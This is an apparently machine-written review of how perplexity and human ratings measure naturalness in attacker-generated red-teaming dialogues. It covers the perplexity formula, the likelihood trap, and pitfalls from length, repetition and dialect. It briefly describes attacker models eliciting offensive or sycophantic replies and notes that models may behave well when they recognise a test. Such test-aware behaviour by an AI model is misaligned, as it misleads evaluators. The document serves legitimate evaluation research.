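# Perplexity and human judgement as measures of naturalness in machine-generated adversarial dialogues

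## What naturalness means and how perplexity is calculated

Red teaming is the deliberate search for inputs that make an AI system behave badly, so that the faults can be fixed. Searching by hand is slow, so researchers often use a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, which produces text by predicting what comes next. This attacker model writes the user's side of a test conversation, and the target model, the one under test, replies as it would to any user. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used an attacker model to write half a million opening questions for a large chatbot. A third model flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies, or 3.7%, as offensive. Later work such as *There are Levels to It* (2025) trains the attacker model to plan across a whole conversation.

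An adversarial dialogue is a conversation written to draw unwanted behaviour from the model being tested. The subject can be harmless. Suppose a user asks how many days a leap year has, and the chatbot correctly answers 366. The user replies that the answer is 365 and that a teacher said so. The chatbot explains that February has an extra day, and the user insists again, now annoyed. The tester wants to know whether the chatbot keeps to 366 or gives in.

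If an attacker model wrote the user's messages, the tester has to show that a real person might argue that way. Researchers usually rely on human ratings and on perplexity, a number calculated from a language model's probabilities. Both are called "naturalness", but they measure different things.

### Why testers want natural dialogues

The most common reason for wanting natural test inputs is to find failures that ordinary users could encounter. Perez and colleagues ask for well-formed language for this reason. They contrast it with the strings of nonsense characters that automated searches often produce when they use the target model's internal gradients. Such a string proves that a failure exists, but few customers will type it. *NaturalAdversaries* (Gabriel, Palangi and Choi, 2022) makes the same case for text classifiers and looks for failures that could plausibly turn up after deployment.

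Developers also train on the failures they find. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ASTPrompter* that likely text makes the most useful negative examples, which show a model what not to do. Their support is indirect, since they infer this from earlier work in which models learned more effectively from low-perplexity data during pre-training.

Gabriel and colleagues tested this more directly by fine-tuning a hate-speech classifier on 150 adversarial examples at a time and measuring it on a separate test suite. The examples that people rated most natural raised its score from 55.01 to 56.69, the largest gain of the four methods compared. But the examples rated least natural raised it to 55.92, slightly more than a set whose naturalness rating was more than twice as high. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, no set of examples made any real difference.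 These results are weak evidence for the training argument, though it may well be right.

Another worry is that a model may behave well because it has recognised the conversation as a test. Fattahi (2026), whose paper has the same title as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists the ability to recognise tests among that report's findings.

### Fluency, likelihood and realism

Fluency is how well formed and easy to read a text is. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) reproduces a typical rating guideline, which covers grammar, repetition, common usage and clear meaning, and counts misspellings as faults.

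A text's likelihood under a model is the probability that a particular language model assigns to it. Hardy and colleagues distinguish likelihood from fluency because, they point out, earlier attacker models could write fluent prompts that were still far from the inputs the target model would normally receive. The researchers therefore looked for prompts that were both fluent and likely.

Realism is how plausible it is that a text or conversation came from real use of the system. It differs from fluency, and a text can have either quality without the other. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026), which studies language models as stand-ins for human users, gives examples of both cases. One real Reddit commenter in its data, discussing a video game, wrote "i have a force a nature at his head" and misspelled "frustrated".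 A rater following the guideline above would mark that down, but it is as realistic as text can be because a person wrote it in that setting.

The opposite case comes from a trip-planning task in which the assistant opened by asking how the user was doing. The human said fine, thanks. A chat model playing the user said it was good, was in town for the day, and wanted recommendations for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. The grammar is correct, but people rarely answer a greeting with a list of requirements. Across the chat models in the study, simulated users expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message on average, compared with 0.9 for real people.

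A set of messages can also be unrealistic even when each message is realistic by itself. When Perez and colleagues trained their attacker model with rewards for drawing offensive replies, its success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", mostly in variations on what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Any one of those questions could come from a real user, but together they are a very poor sample of what users ask.

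Studies often combine these meanings. In *NaturalAdversaries*, crowd workers judged whether a text was coherent, well formed and likely to be human-written. The first two criteria concern fluency. The third is closer to realism, though "likely" here means a rater's guess, not a model's probability. Human-written text can still be unlike real use, because people write plenty of text that no ordinary user would send. Perez and colleagues compared their generated questions with human-written ones from paid adversaries, and 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method.

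Combining the criteria makes the result hard to interpret. On hate speech, the best version of the NaturalAdversaries method scored 73% for naturalness, while HotFlip, an older method that swaps words using the classifier's gradients, scored 27%. HotFlip may have scored lower because its swaps broke the grammar, or because they produced grammatical sentences that nobody would write, and a tester would respond to those two problems differently.

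*Automating Text Naturalness Evaluation of NLG Systems* (2020) defines fluency as ease of understanding and naturalness as the chance that a human wrote the text. More recent work has not settled on that usage. *DEEPAMBIGQA* (2025) describes a human study of "question naturalness" whose guideline asks for fluency and describes fluent text as avoiding phrasing that might suggest a machine or a non-native speaker. By that rule, a real user writing in a second language counts as unnatural, which is an odd result when testing a chatbot with users around the world.

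### The perplexity formula

Perplexity measures how likely a text is under a language model. To calculate it, a program first splits the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* that rare words are split into smaller known pieces, so every token is in the model's vocabulary.

At each position, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, based on the tokens before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the probability of the whole text. This product shrinks with every added token, so long texts come out less probable than short ones whatever they contain. Perplexity corrects for length by inverting the product and taking its nth root, where n is the number of tokens:

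PPL = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ that of the second token given the first, and so on. An equivalent form uses natural logarithms:

PPL = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n )

The surprise of a token is −ln p, which is zero when the token was certain and larger the less probable it was. Log perplexity is the average surprise per token, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. Programs work with logarithms because a product of thousands of small probabilities becomes too small for a computer to store.

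If a message has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2, the product of the probabilities is 0.0025. The inverse of that is 400, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 400, about 4.47. Perplexity can also be calculated from the tokens' surprises, the negative natural logs of their probabilities. Here the surprises are about 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61. Their average is about 1.50, and the exponential of 1.50 is again about 4.5. Some papers report perplexity (4.47 in this example) and others report log perplexity (1.50), so a reader comparing two studies has to check which measure each one uses.

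A perplexity of 4.47 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among about four and a half equally probable tokens. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three words, red, blue and green. If a model gives each word a probability of one third, any text in the language has a perplexity of 3. If the model instead gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each, the perplexity of "red red red red blue" drops to 1.89. Because the same text can have different perplexities under different models, a perplexity means little unless its author names the scoring model, the model whose probabilities went into the formula.

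### Scoring a message given the earlier turns

A message in a dialogue has a context, and the formula can take account of it. Let c stand for everything said so far and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the new message. Kang and colleagues calculate:

PPL(y | c) = exp( −(1/n) × Σ ln p(yᵢ | c, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) )

The sum and the token count n include only the tokens of the new message. The earlier turns affect the probabilities of those tokens.

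Including the earlier turns can change the score a good deal. "365" is an improbable token without context and a much less improbable one just after an exchange about leap years. Suppose that context raises the probability of the third token in the example above from 0.1 to 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged. The product becomes 0.01, its inverse is 100, and the perplexity falls from 4.47 to 3.16. Context can also raise perplexity. The same objection would score worse in a conversation about cake recipes than it does alone. A study that scores each message in isolation therefore does not measure whether the message fits the conversation, and its figures are not comparable with those of a study that includes the earlier turns.

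Hardy and colleagues score each attacker message given the conversation so far, using the target model itself as the scoring model. They describe the result as the probability that the prompt would emerge naturally from the system under test. More precisely, it is the probability that the target model would write the message. This is reasonable to measure in their experiments, where models without chat training continue Reddit conversations. It is a less obvious choice for a chatbot trained to speak as an assistant, because the messages that matter there are the ones a user would type.

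### Scoring a model and scoring a text

Perplexity depends on a text and a model, and researchers use it in two different ways according to which of them they hold fixed.

Researchers compare language models by measuring how well each one predicts the same human text. A lower perplexity means better prediction. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of three models trained on the Wall Street Journal and tested on another 1.5 million words from the newspaper. The model that used only how common each word is had a perplexity of 962. The model that took the previous word into account had a perplexity of 170, and the one that took the previous two into account had a perplexity of 109.

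To score texts, researchers compare their perplexity under the same fixed model. A red-teaming study does this when it reports the perplexity of its attacker's messages. Researchers who study text generators call this measure generative perplexity and usually compute it with GPT-2-large, an old OpenAI model. In *Open CDLM*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explicitly distinguish it from the generating model's perplexity on held-out human text, although the formula looks the same.

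Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show where the two part ways. Call the distribution of human text P, the scoring model R and the generator G. The average surprise of a whole text then splits into two terms:

Scoring a model on human text: H(P) + D(P‖R)

Scoring generated text: H(G) + D(G‖R)

H is entropy, a measure of how varied and unpredictable the texts themselves are. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Dividing either sum by the length and taking the exponential gives a perplexity. When researchers score a model, H(P) is the same for every model on the test, so a lower total means a closer match to human text. When they score generated text, H(G) depends on the generator and can fall simply because its output has become less varied. More importantly, P does not appear in the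 second line, so human text affects the calculation only through what R learned in training.

A generator therefore gets the best possible score by always producing the sequence to which R assigns the highest probability. Such a generator scores better than a perfect copy of R, because the copy would also produce less probable sequences as often as R's probabilities imply.

The problem also appears in experiments. Franca and Tong built a "generator" that lists the 400 most common tokens in order of frequency, beginning with a comma and "the", then repeats the list. Its output scored 19.6 under the usual scorer, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 20.7 for Plaid, a trained text generator with 1.3 billion parameters. The list probably scores so well because the scoring model can predict it easily once it starts to repeat; *Generative Frontiers* (2026) also warns that highly repetitive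 text can get competitive scores. Jiang and colleagues copied one passage of human writing 512 times. The collection scored 6.43, against 15.14 for 512 different real passages, so a tester who looked only at the score would prefer the copies to a varied sample of human writing.

Kang and colleagues report both uses of perplexity for the same models. Qwen3-14B, a chat model, had a perplexity of 86.0 on real Reddit comments and 3.3 on the comments it generated itself. The low score on its own comments makes them look very natural, but the high score on real comments shows that it predicts human commenters very badly. Its base version, which has not had the chat training, scored 13.3 on the human comments and 21.2 on its own. The chat version of Llama 3.1 8B did not follow Qwen's chat pattern on conversations between people and chatbots, scoring 5.3 on the human messages and 9.5 on its own.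 Even so, a low perplexity on generated text does not show that a model predicts human writing well.

The argument from variety concerns collections of texts, but a tester may want to score a single message. In *Småprat*, Adewumi, Brännvall and colleagues (2021) trained Swedish chatbots on several sets of conversations and had people rate the replies of three of them. Raters judged the replies human-like 57% of the time for the chatbot with a test perplexity of 7.1, 46% for the one at 24.0, and 20% for the one at 51.7. These perplexities measure how well each chatbot predicted Swedish that people had written, and each chatbot had a different test set. The study reports no perplexity for the replies that the raters saw, so it doesn't show that low-perplexity text seems human. Showing that would require ratings and perplexities for the same texts. Where researchers have paired them, ratings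 rise with probability only up to a point and then fall, a finding called "the likelihood trap".

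## Why the most predictable text is not the most natural

The best evidence in perplexity's favour comes from research on chatbots. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) trained several versions of Meena, a Google chatbot, on 40 billion words of social media conversation. The versions differed in size, design and training time, so some predicted human conversation better than others. Crowd workers chatted with each version and labelled whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific, because it would suit dozens of other remarks equally well.

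The researchers averaged the percentage of sensible replies and the percentage of specific ones into a single score. Versions with lower perplexity on human conversation scored higher, and a linear fit on perplexity accounted for 93% of the variation in scores between versions (R² = 0.93). The link was just as strong (0.94) when every version replied to the same 1,477 conversation openings. The version with the lowest perplexity, 10.2, scored 72%, while people scored 86%. The score also seems to capture something close to realism, since it closely matched workers' direct judgements, across several chatbots, of whether a reply looked like one a person might give.

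Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, got a less clear result with BlenderBot, a family of chatbots from Facebook. Their judges read two conversations side by side and chose the speaker they would rather talk to for a long time, or the one that sounded more human. The largest BlenderBot, with 9.4 billion parameters, had an average perplexity of 8.59 on four sets of human conversations, slightly better than the 8.98 of the 2.7-billion version. Yet judges said they would rather talk to the smaller one 56% of the time, and the two sounded about equally human when judges compared each with Meena. The 56% is weak evidence by itself, since a 57% win over about 140 comparisons elsewhere in the study was not statistically significant.

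A language model only supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure, called decoding, uses them to pick the words. In a more telling comparison, Roller and colleagues ran the same 2.7-billion-parameter model with standard decoding and again with a rule that every reply must have at least 20 tokens. With standard decoding, judges found it more engaging than Meena 50% of the time and more human 46% of the time. With the length rule, those figures rose to 75% and 65%. The model's perplexity on human text was the same in both cases, but its average reply grew from 9.5 tokens to 21.3. People chatting with each other averaged 18.

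Later researchers have accepted both findings but have not quite settled how perplexity relates to human judgement. *AfriWOZ* (Adewumi, Adeyemi and colleagues, 2022), a study of chatbots for six African languages, cites the Meena correlation and adds that the link with human judgement "is not always straightforward", but still uses perplexity as its only automatic measure.

A more basic problem for a red-teaming study is that the Meena and BlenderBot perplexities, like those of the Swedish chatbots, measure models rather than texts. A tester cannot infer from the correlation of 0.93 across versions of Meena whether a message with a perplexity of 10 is more natural than one with a perplexity of 30.

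The Meena experiments do include some evidence about texts, and it points the other way. Adiwardana and colleagues asked their best model "Why do you like the ocean?" and searched for its most probable replies. They used beam search, a decoding procedure that keeps the most probable unfinished sentences at each step and extends them. The top result was "Why don't you like the ocean?", and most of the others were variations on not liking the ocean but loving it. When they drew replies at random instead, they got people who liked snorkelling, people who found the sea soothing, and someone who had moved to Hawaii to study marine biology. All of these were much less probable. (The paper scores them between −13 and −18 and labels this the log probability per token, which can hardly be right, since random guessing among the model's 8,000 tokens would average about −9.)

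They also tried drawing several random replies and keeping the most probable. Choosing from 20 replies raised the score by about 10 percentage points over taking a single random reply. Choosing from 400, which favours probable text more strongly, made the replies less sensible than choosing from 20.

### The likelihood trap

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, measured how human ratings of text change with its probability. They had GPT-2 continue texts from roughly their first 20 words and chose 100 continuations that covered a wide range of probabilities. The study had 146 crowdworkers (136 passed the qualifying test, according to an appendix) rate these on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log probability up to about −58 and then fell, which the researchers called the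 likelihood trap.

The −58 is the log probability of a whole continuation, so it must be divided by the number of tokens before it can be compared with a perplexity. The continuations in the study's main experiments each had 30 tokens. If the same length applies here, −58 means an average surprise of 1.94 per token and a perplexity of about 6.9. The last column below applies the same conversion to the researchers' examples from both sides of the turning point.

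| Opening | Continuation | Log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complaint about a company's phone menu | Nonsense with invented words | −229 | about 2,070 |
| The same complaint | A further grumble that the company is making excuses | −86 | 17.6 |
| The same complaint | A few new words, then the opening again | −23 | 2.2 |
| A report on the Atlanta Falcons football team | A comparison with the 2010 team | −74 | 11.8 |
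| The same report | A few new words, then the opening again | −14 | 1.6 |

The labels "nonsense", "reasonable" and "repetition" are the researchers' own, and the workers judged only overall quality. But the examples show why a low perplexity score can be a bad sign. The two most probable continuations mostly copy the opening, and a reader can see that they don't progress.

The shape of the curve is more trustworthy than its exact turning point. The curve has about twenty points, each the average rating of five continuations. When five workers rated the same items, their agreement on which of two continuations was better was only 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The researchers also collected a second round of ratings at a different time of day and got the same ranking of decoding methods, which suggests that the averages are stable even if individual judgements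 are not.

The turning point also can't serve as a general threshold, because the usual probability of a continuation depends on the opening. Zhang and colleagues found that for some openings almost everything GPT-2 wrote had a log probability below −58, while for others nearly half was above it. The same must be true of conversations. After a chatbot has explained leap years, "Are you sure?" is a very predictable reply from a user, and a natural one. As the researchers point out, "I don't know" is also a reasonable remark, and it becomes a problem when a chatbot says it on every turn.

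Even below the turning point, probability appears to be an incomplete guide to quality. In another experiment, the researchers built a decoding method that favoured texts with a high overall probability but threw out any with a log probability above −58, which should have kept the benefits of probable text while avoiding the trap. When they compared methods at the same level of variety, workers rated its output below that of every other method. The researchers then paired continuations that had equal log probabilities but came from different decoding methods. Workers clearly preferred continuations from one common method, which leans towards probable words at every step, to purely random ones. Since the probabilities were equal, the difference in quality must have come from something that probability does not measure.

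### Text with the usual amount of information

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022), in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*, offer an explanation from information theory for why ratings fall when text is too predictable. The theory measures how much information a text carries by how surprising it is. People use language to tell each other things, so a text with very little information is dull because the reader could have guessed it. A text with far too much is hard to follow. Text that seems human should therefore carry about as much information as human text usually does.

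The researchers call this the expected information hypothesis. In symbols, let I(y) be the total surprise of a text y, and H the average surprise of natural texts of that kind, which is their entropy. The hypothesis is that human-like text usually satisfies

H − ε ≤ I(y) ≤ H + ε

for some small margin ε. Nobody can calculate H for human language exactly, so the researchers used a language model as a stand-in. This is reasonable only to the extent that the model predicts human text well.

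The researchers tested the idea on two tasks, writing a story from a prompt and summarising a news article. They drew 100 random texts from the model for each prompt or article and averaged their surprise to estimate H. They set the margin at one standard deviation of the surprise of the model's random texts. They also generated texts with several decoding methods and had five people rate each of 200 examples per method and task. The story raters judged fluency and naturalness.

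The human-written stories and the best-rated generated ones clustered around the model's average. Texts within the margin got significantly higher ratings than texts outside it, and the good texts fell inside it more often than random draws from the model did. The badly rated stories mostly carried too little information, which is another case of the likelihood trap. The pattern held when the researchers divided by length, so it can't be explained simply by bad stories being short. They describe the evidence as preliminary, and it covers only English. Because so many of the bad stories were too predictable, the results are weaker evidence about text that is too surprising.

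The hypothesis is that good text usually has a normal amount of information, but a normal amount doesn't guarantee that the text is good. Random draws from a model have the model's average surprise almost by definition, since the researchers estimated the average from such draws. Yet when Zhang and colleagues compared decoding methods, plain random draws from GPT-2 got the worst ratings.

The two studies also seem to disagree about how predictable the best text is. For one of the openings Zhang and colleagues plotted, 99.5% of GPT-2's random continuations were less probable than the turning point. Readers' favourites would then be much more predictable than the model's average, whereas Meister and colleagues place good text close to that average. One likely reason is that a person picks an improbable word because it says what they mean, while a random draw picks it by chance and quite often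 makes a mistake. If so, machine text that is as surprising as human text could still look much worse.

### A student survey with scripts for "Friends"

*Correspondence Between Perplexity Scores and Human Evaluation of Generated TV-Show Scripts*, a bachelor's research project at TU Delft by Keukeleire, Viering and colleagues, tested that prediction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 216 episodes of the sitcom "Friends" and used it to generate new scenes under 81 decoding settings. Perplexity ranged from 1.1 to 7.9. Twenty real episodes that the model had not seen averaged 5.4, so selecting for the lowest perplexity would have favoured most of the generated scripts over the real ones.

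The researchers then ran an online survey in which 226 people rated each of ten short scripts, two real and eight generated, for realism, coherence and creativity. Realism meant how plausible the text was as a TV script. The figures below are averages over the two scripts in each group, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Scripts | Perplexity | Realism | Coherence | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real episodes | 5.1 and 5.8 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
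| Generated, low perplexity | 1.65 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Generated, chosen by hand as the best | 1.9 and 2.3 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Generated, perplexity close to real episodes | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| Generated, high perplexity | 7.85 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 4.5 |

The generated scripts that matched the real ones in perplexity scored 2.9 for realism, while the real ones scored 8.0. In one of them a character replies "Nonstop acting? Rach that's a world of trouble", which sounds like a sitcom line but has no discernible meaning. The low-perplexity scripts did better on realism and worse on creativity. In one, the friends mostly walk into a café and say hi to each other. People rated it fairly realistic (5.1) and very uncreative (2.3), which seems right.

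The student survey had many raters but very few texts, so its 226 opinions about two scripts can't be generalised to other scripts. The perplexity figures were calculated for whole generated files, but people read only excerpts. The students chose two of the scripts by hand and left out the files with the lowest perplexity because these only repeated a few words. That was sensible, but it means the survey didn't measure how badly people would have rated those files. The perplexities are also probably too low, because the students calculated them as two to the power of the model's loss, and software for GPT-2 normally gives the loss in natural logarithms. If it did so here, the real episodes averaged about 11.4, not 5.4, although the order of the scripts would stay the same.

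GPT-2 is also a very old model. A current one could probably write at the human level of surprise with far fewer blunders, so these ratings shouldn't be applied to modern attacker models. Low-perplexity dialogue was rated the most realistic among these eight scripts, but the survey doesn't establish that this is true in general. The counterexample still applies, though, because people found one set of dialogue convincing and another close to gibberish even though both had about the same perplexity under the same model.

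### Models trained on human preferences

GPT-2 learned only to predict text. Chat models, which researchers call aligned models, go through further training that rewards answers people prefer. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) examines how that training affects the relationship between probability and quality. The answer depends on whether one compares single texts or collections of texts.

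The usual training method starts from an ordinary language model, here called the original model, and a reward model, which is a program that has learned from human choices to score answers. The ideal result of the training has a simple form. If p(y) is the probability of a text under the original model and r(y) is its reward, then its probability under the aligned model is

p₊(y) = p(y) × exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

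where β sets how closely the aligned model must stick to the original one, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

log p₊(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

If we average both sides over many texts drawn from the aligned model, the law of large numbers implies that the left side will be close to a fixed value, the negative of the aligned model's entropy. Z is also fixed, so the average log probability under the original model and the average reward (divided by β) must add up to roughly a constant. One can therefore rise only if the other falls. For example, if β = 1 and the constant is −60, a collection with an average reward of 5 must have an average log probability of about −65, and one with an average reward of 10 must have about −70.

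This argument puts no such limit on a single text, whose log probability and reward can both be high or both be low. The two may well often rise together, because the original model learned from human writing and people tend to prefer competent writing.

Tan and colleagues tested a chat-trained version of Llama 2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They drew 2,000 answers under each of 25 decoding settings and scored every answer with the original model and the reward model. Among individual answers, more probable ones tended to receive higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Across the settings, the correlation was −0.93, and settings that produced less probable text tended to receive higher rewards. Statisticians call this kind of reversal between individuals and groups Simpson's paradox.

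This result is of limited use to testers for two reasons. First, "quality" here is the score of a reward model trained to recognise helpful answers, which are very different from realistic user messages, and no person rated the texts. Second, the −0.93 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 50,000 collections behind it are resampled from the 25 original batches, so it mostly reflects how those 25 settings compare with one another.

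Still, the reversal matters for red-teaming studies, which usually report the average perplexity of everything an attacker model wrote. Even if a tester had shown that people prefer the more probable of two individual messages, she could not conclude that the attacker with the lower average perplexity writes better messages. She would also have to compare people's ratings of the two attackers' messages.

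### Machine text is often more predictable than human text

Minimising perplexity often pushes an attacker model away from human writing, because human writing is not the most predictable text. In an early large comparison, *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) collected tens of thousands of answers to the same questions from people and from the first public version of ChatGPT, in English and Chinese. They scored the answers with small GPT-2 models. In both languages, ChatGPT's answers had lower perplexities and clustered at the low end, while the human answers had a long tail of high values. This held for both whole answers and single sentences.

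Volunteers who browsed the answers described differences that would produce such a gap. They said ChatGPT kept to the question and wrote formally, starting with a definition and ending with a summary, while people wandered off the subject, joked, used slang and wrote "LOL". The English human answers averaged 143 words, against 198 for ChatGPT's, but used a larger vocabulary.

Although its ChatGPT results are now dated, the study's human tests show that preference and realism can differ within the same set of texts. Frequent ChatGPT users who looked at single English answers identified the machine's 81% of the time, while people who had never heard of ChatGPT did so only 48% of the time. In a separate comparison of paired answers, frequent users found ChatGPT's more predictable answer the more helpful one 57% of the time.

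In a more recent example, *Please Make it Sound like Human*, Paneru (2026) trained three language models to rewrite stiff machine prose in the style of the human originals, and measured the results with GPT-2. The human texts had a perplexity of 23.69, while the rewrites by Mistral-7B, the largest of the three models, had 9.03. If lower perplexity meant more natural prose, Mistral's rewrites would be far more natural than the human writing they were meant to imitate.

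Mistral's text had low perplexity but differed statistically from the human text on other measures. Its passages averaged 78 words, against 51 for the human ones, and repeated words much more often, with a share of distinct words of 0.51 compared with 0.78. It also used more than twice as many contractions as people do. The extra length and repetition may explain part of the low perplexity. Paneru did not ask readers which versions they preferred, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would notice these differences.

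Text can also have a perplexity close to that of human writing and still be much harder to read. The other two models in the study were both versions of BART, an older and much smaller kind of model, and their rewrites scored 26.69 and 27.15, close to the human 23.69. Perplexity alone would favour the model that scored 26.69, but it had barely been trained, since Paneru had run it for only ten steps on 128 examples to check that the software worked. On a standard readability scale, its output scored 30, about halfway between the machine prose it started from (14) and the human originals (46), while the better-trained BART scored 45.

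Some models write less predictable text than people do. Both BART models did so by a small margin, as did the base version of Qwen3-14B in the Reddit experiment by Kang and colleagues. The size and direction of the gap depend on the model, how much chat training it had and the decoding procedure. A tester therefore has to measure the gap for her own attacker rather than rely on another study.

### Comparing a score with matched human text

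The perplexity of an attacker's messages is useful when it can be compared with that of human messages, and the aim should be to come close to the human figure, not to get below it. The human messages need to come from a similar situation. For the leap-year conversation, they should come from people disputing a chatbot's correct answer, because an encyclopedia article or a polite request for a recipe is a different kind of writing. The tester also has to score both sets with the same model and treat earlier turns the same way.

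Two sets of dialogues can have the same average perplexity but differ in spread. Guo and colleagues found that human answers differed from ChatGPT's in both spread and typical value, with many more that were hard to predict. Suppose human objections to the chatbot have perplexities from 4 to 90 and average 20, while the attacker's also average 20 but all fall between 18 and 22. The attacker never writes a curt "no it isn't" or the furious, half-spelled paragraph that a real user might send after the third correction. A tester can see this difference, which the mean alone would hide, by plotting both sets of scores.

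If the attacker's scores are clearly lower than the human ones, the messages may be bland, repetitive or stuck on a few phrases. If they are clearly higher, the grammar may have broken down, or the messages may not fit the conversation. Someone has to read a sample to find out which. If the two sets of scores look alike, the tester has found no difference of this kind, but there may be others. The "Friends" scripts passed that test, and people still rated them 2.9 out of 10 for realism.

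## What changes a perplexity score without changing how natural a text is

Even when a tester compares an attacker's messages with well-matched human ones, their perplexity can differ for trivial reasons, such as one set having shorter messages or fewer full stops.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured three such effects in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* ("PLM" means pre-trained language model). They used GPT-2-large to score 2,786 texts from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had selected as good. The texts ranged from 3 to 481 tokens and averaged about 87. The researchers assumed that all of them were well written, so a reliable measure of quality should have given them similar scores.

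### Short texts

Perplexity scores varied greatly, mostly with length. Most texts under 25 tokens scored between 100 and 1,000. Longer texts scored lower, and scores were fairly stable above about 100 tokens.

Perplexity tends to fall as a text gets longer, mainly because a model has very little context for predicting the first words. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, scored a six-sentence explanation of a credit decision with Llama-3.1-8B, adding one sentence at a time. Perplexity was 117.86 for the first sentence, 30.26 for the first two, and 15.10 for all six. *Ask a Local* (2025), which uses perplexity to detect invented facts in chatbot answers, leaves out up to five tokens at the start of each question when it sets its scale, because their scores are often very high.

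Length is only part of the explanation for the Wikipedia results. Some of the short texts are section headings, with the equals signs that mark a heading in the data, and these are hard to predict for other reasons. But Wang and colleagues also split some passages in two, which keeps the words the same. "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" scored 187.9 alone. The sentence before it scored 77.3, and the two together scored 60.6. The token counts imply that the sentence about Nero's popularity scored only about 40 with the previous sentence as context.

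An attacker model's long messages can have lower perplexity than real users' short ones, even if both sound equally natural. Testers should therefore compare messages of similar length.

### Repetition

Wang and colleagues imitated a common fault in generated text by repeating the last few tokens of each text at its end.

| Tokens repeated | Extra copies | Average perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
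|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412.0 | – |
| Last 1 | 1 | 235.4 | 70.2% |
| Last 1 | 3 | 87.8 | 24.6% |
| Last 5 | 3 | 21.9 | 0.9% |
| Last 10 | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

The researchers conclude that even one repeated token lowers perplexity, but in their data it raised the perplexity of 70% of the texts. The average still fell because a few texts started with very high scores (the standard deviation was 3,546). Longer repeats clearly lower perplexity, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. The copies also lengthen the text, which lowers perplexity further.

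In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) altered models' internal activity to make them mention subjects such as yoga. Strong alterations produced text like "initially initially initially". The perplexity scores did not match the ratings of coherence, and the researchers concluded that the scores meant very little.

### Simple text and unusual words

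Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared several ways of making a model write about a chosen subject. They measured perplexity with OLMo2-13B, an open model, and had a larger model rate fluency. Its ratings agreed fairly well with the researchers' own. These are five of their examples:

| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 4.29 |
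| Two plain sentences about the carrot's root and its vitamins | 5.15 |
| A statement about London's financial district and population | 14.41 |
| The start of a fairy tale about a rabbit who dreams of the sun | 17.47 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 |

The carrot question is grammatical, but it scores badly because "carrot" is improbable after "the sound of the" and the sentence is too short for the other words to make up for it. Red-teaming conversations are often about odd subjects, so a well-written one may score badly for the same reason.

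Across 48 combinations of model and method, average perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with average fluency. The share of distinct words in a text had a correlation of 0.81, partly because the methods that damaged fluency tended to do so by repeating the subject, which lowers that share. The researchers doubt that this measure would detect subtler faults. The perplexity correlation compares averages, so perplexity might still help to pick the more fluent of two individual texts.

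### Punctuation, spelling and dialect

When Wang and colleagues deleted the last punctuation mark from each text, average perplexity rose from 169 to 280. Again, a few extreme cases probably account for most of the rise. If the study's "normal ratio" means the same here as it does for repetition, perplexity rose in only 12.5% of texts. The example that the paper stresses, where perplexity nearly doubled from 953 to 1,871, is a heading whose last "punctuation mark" is an equals sign. In an ordinary sentence, deleting the full stop lowered perplexity from 140 to 107. That is a fall of about a quarter, which is large given that many people leave out full stops when they chat. Deleting a token raises a text's perplexity if the model had given that token a high probability, and lowers it if the probability was low.

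Spelling and dialect affect perplexity more. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) used open models from three families to score texts in standard American English and altered versions of the same texts. The table gives the perplexity of each altered version divided by that of the standard version, so 2 means twice as high.

| Change | Short passages | Tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of characters dropped | 12.53 | 9.64 |
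| 5% of characters dropped | 3.52 | 3.06 |
| African American Vernacular English | 3.13 | 2.89 |
| Capitals at random | 2.36 | 1.46 |
| Every other letter in capitals | 0.73 | 0.38 |
| Translation into French | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Translation into Khmer | 0.24 | 0.05 |

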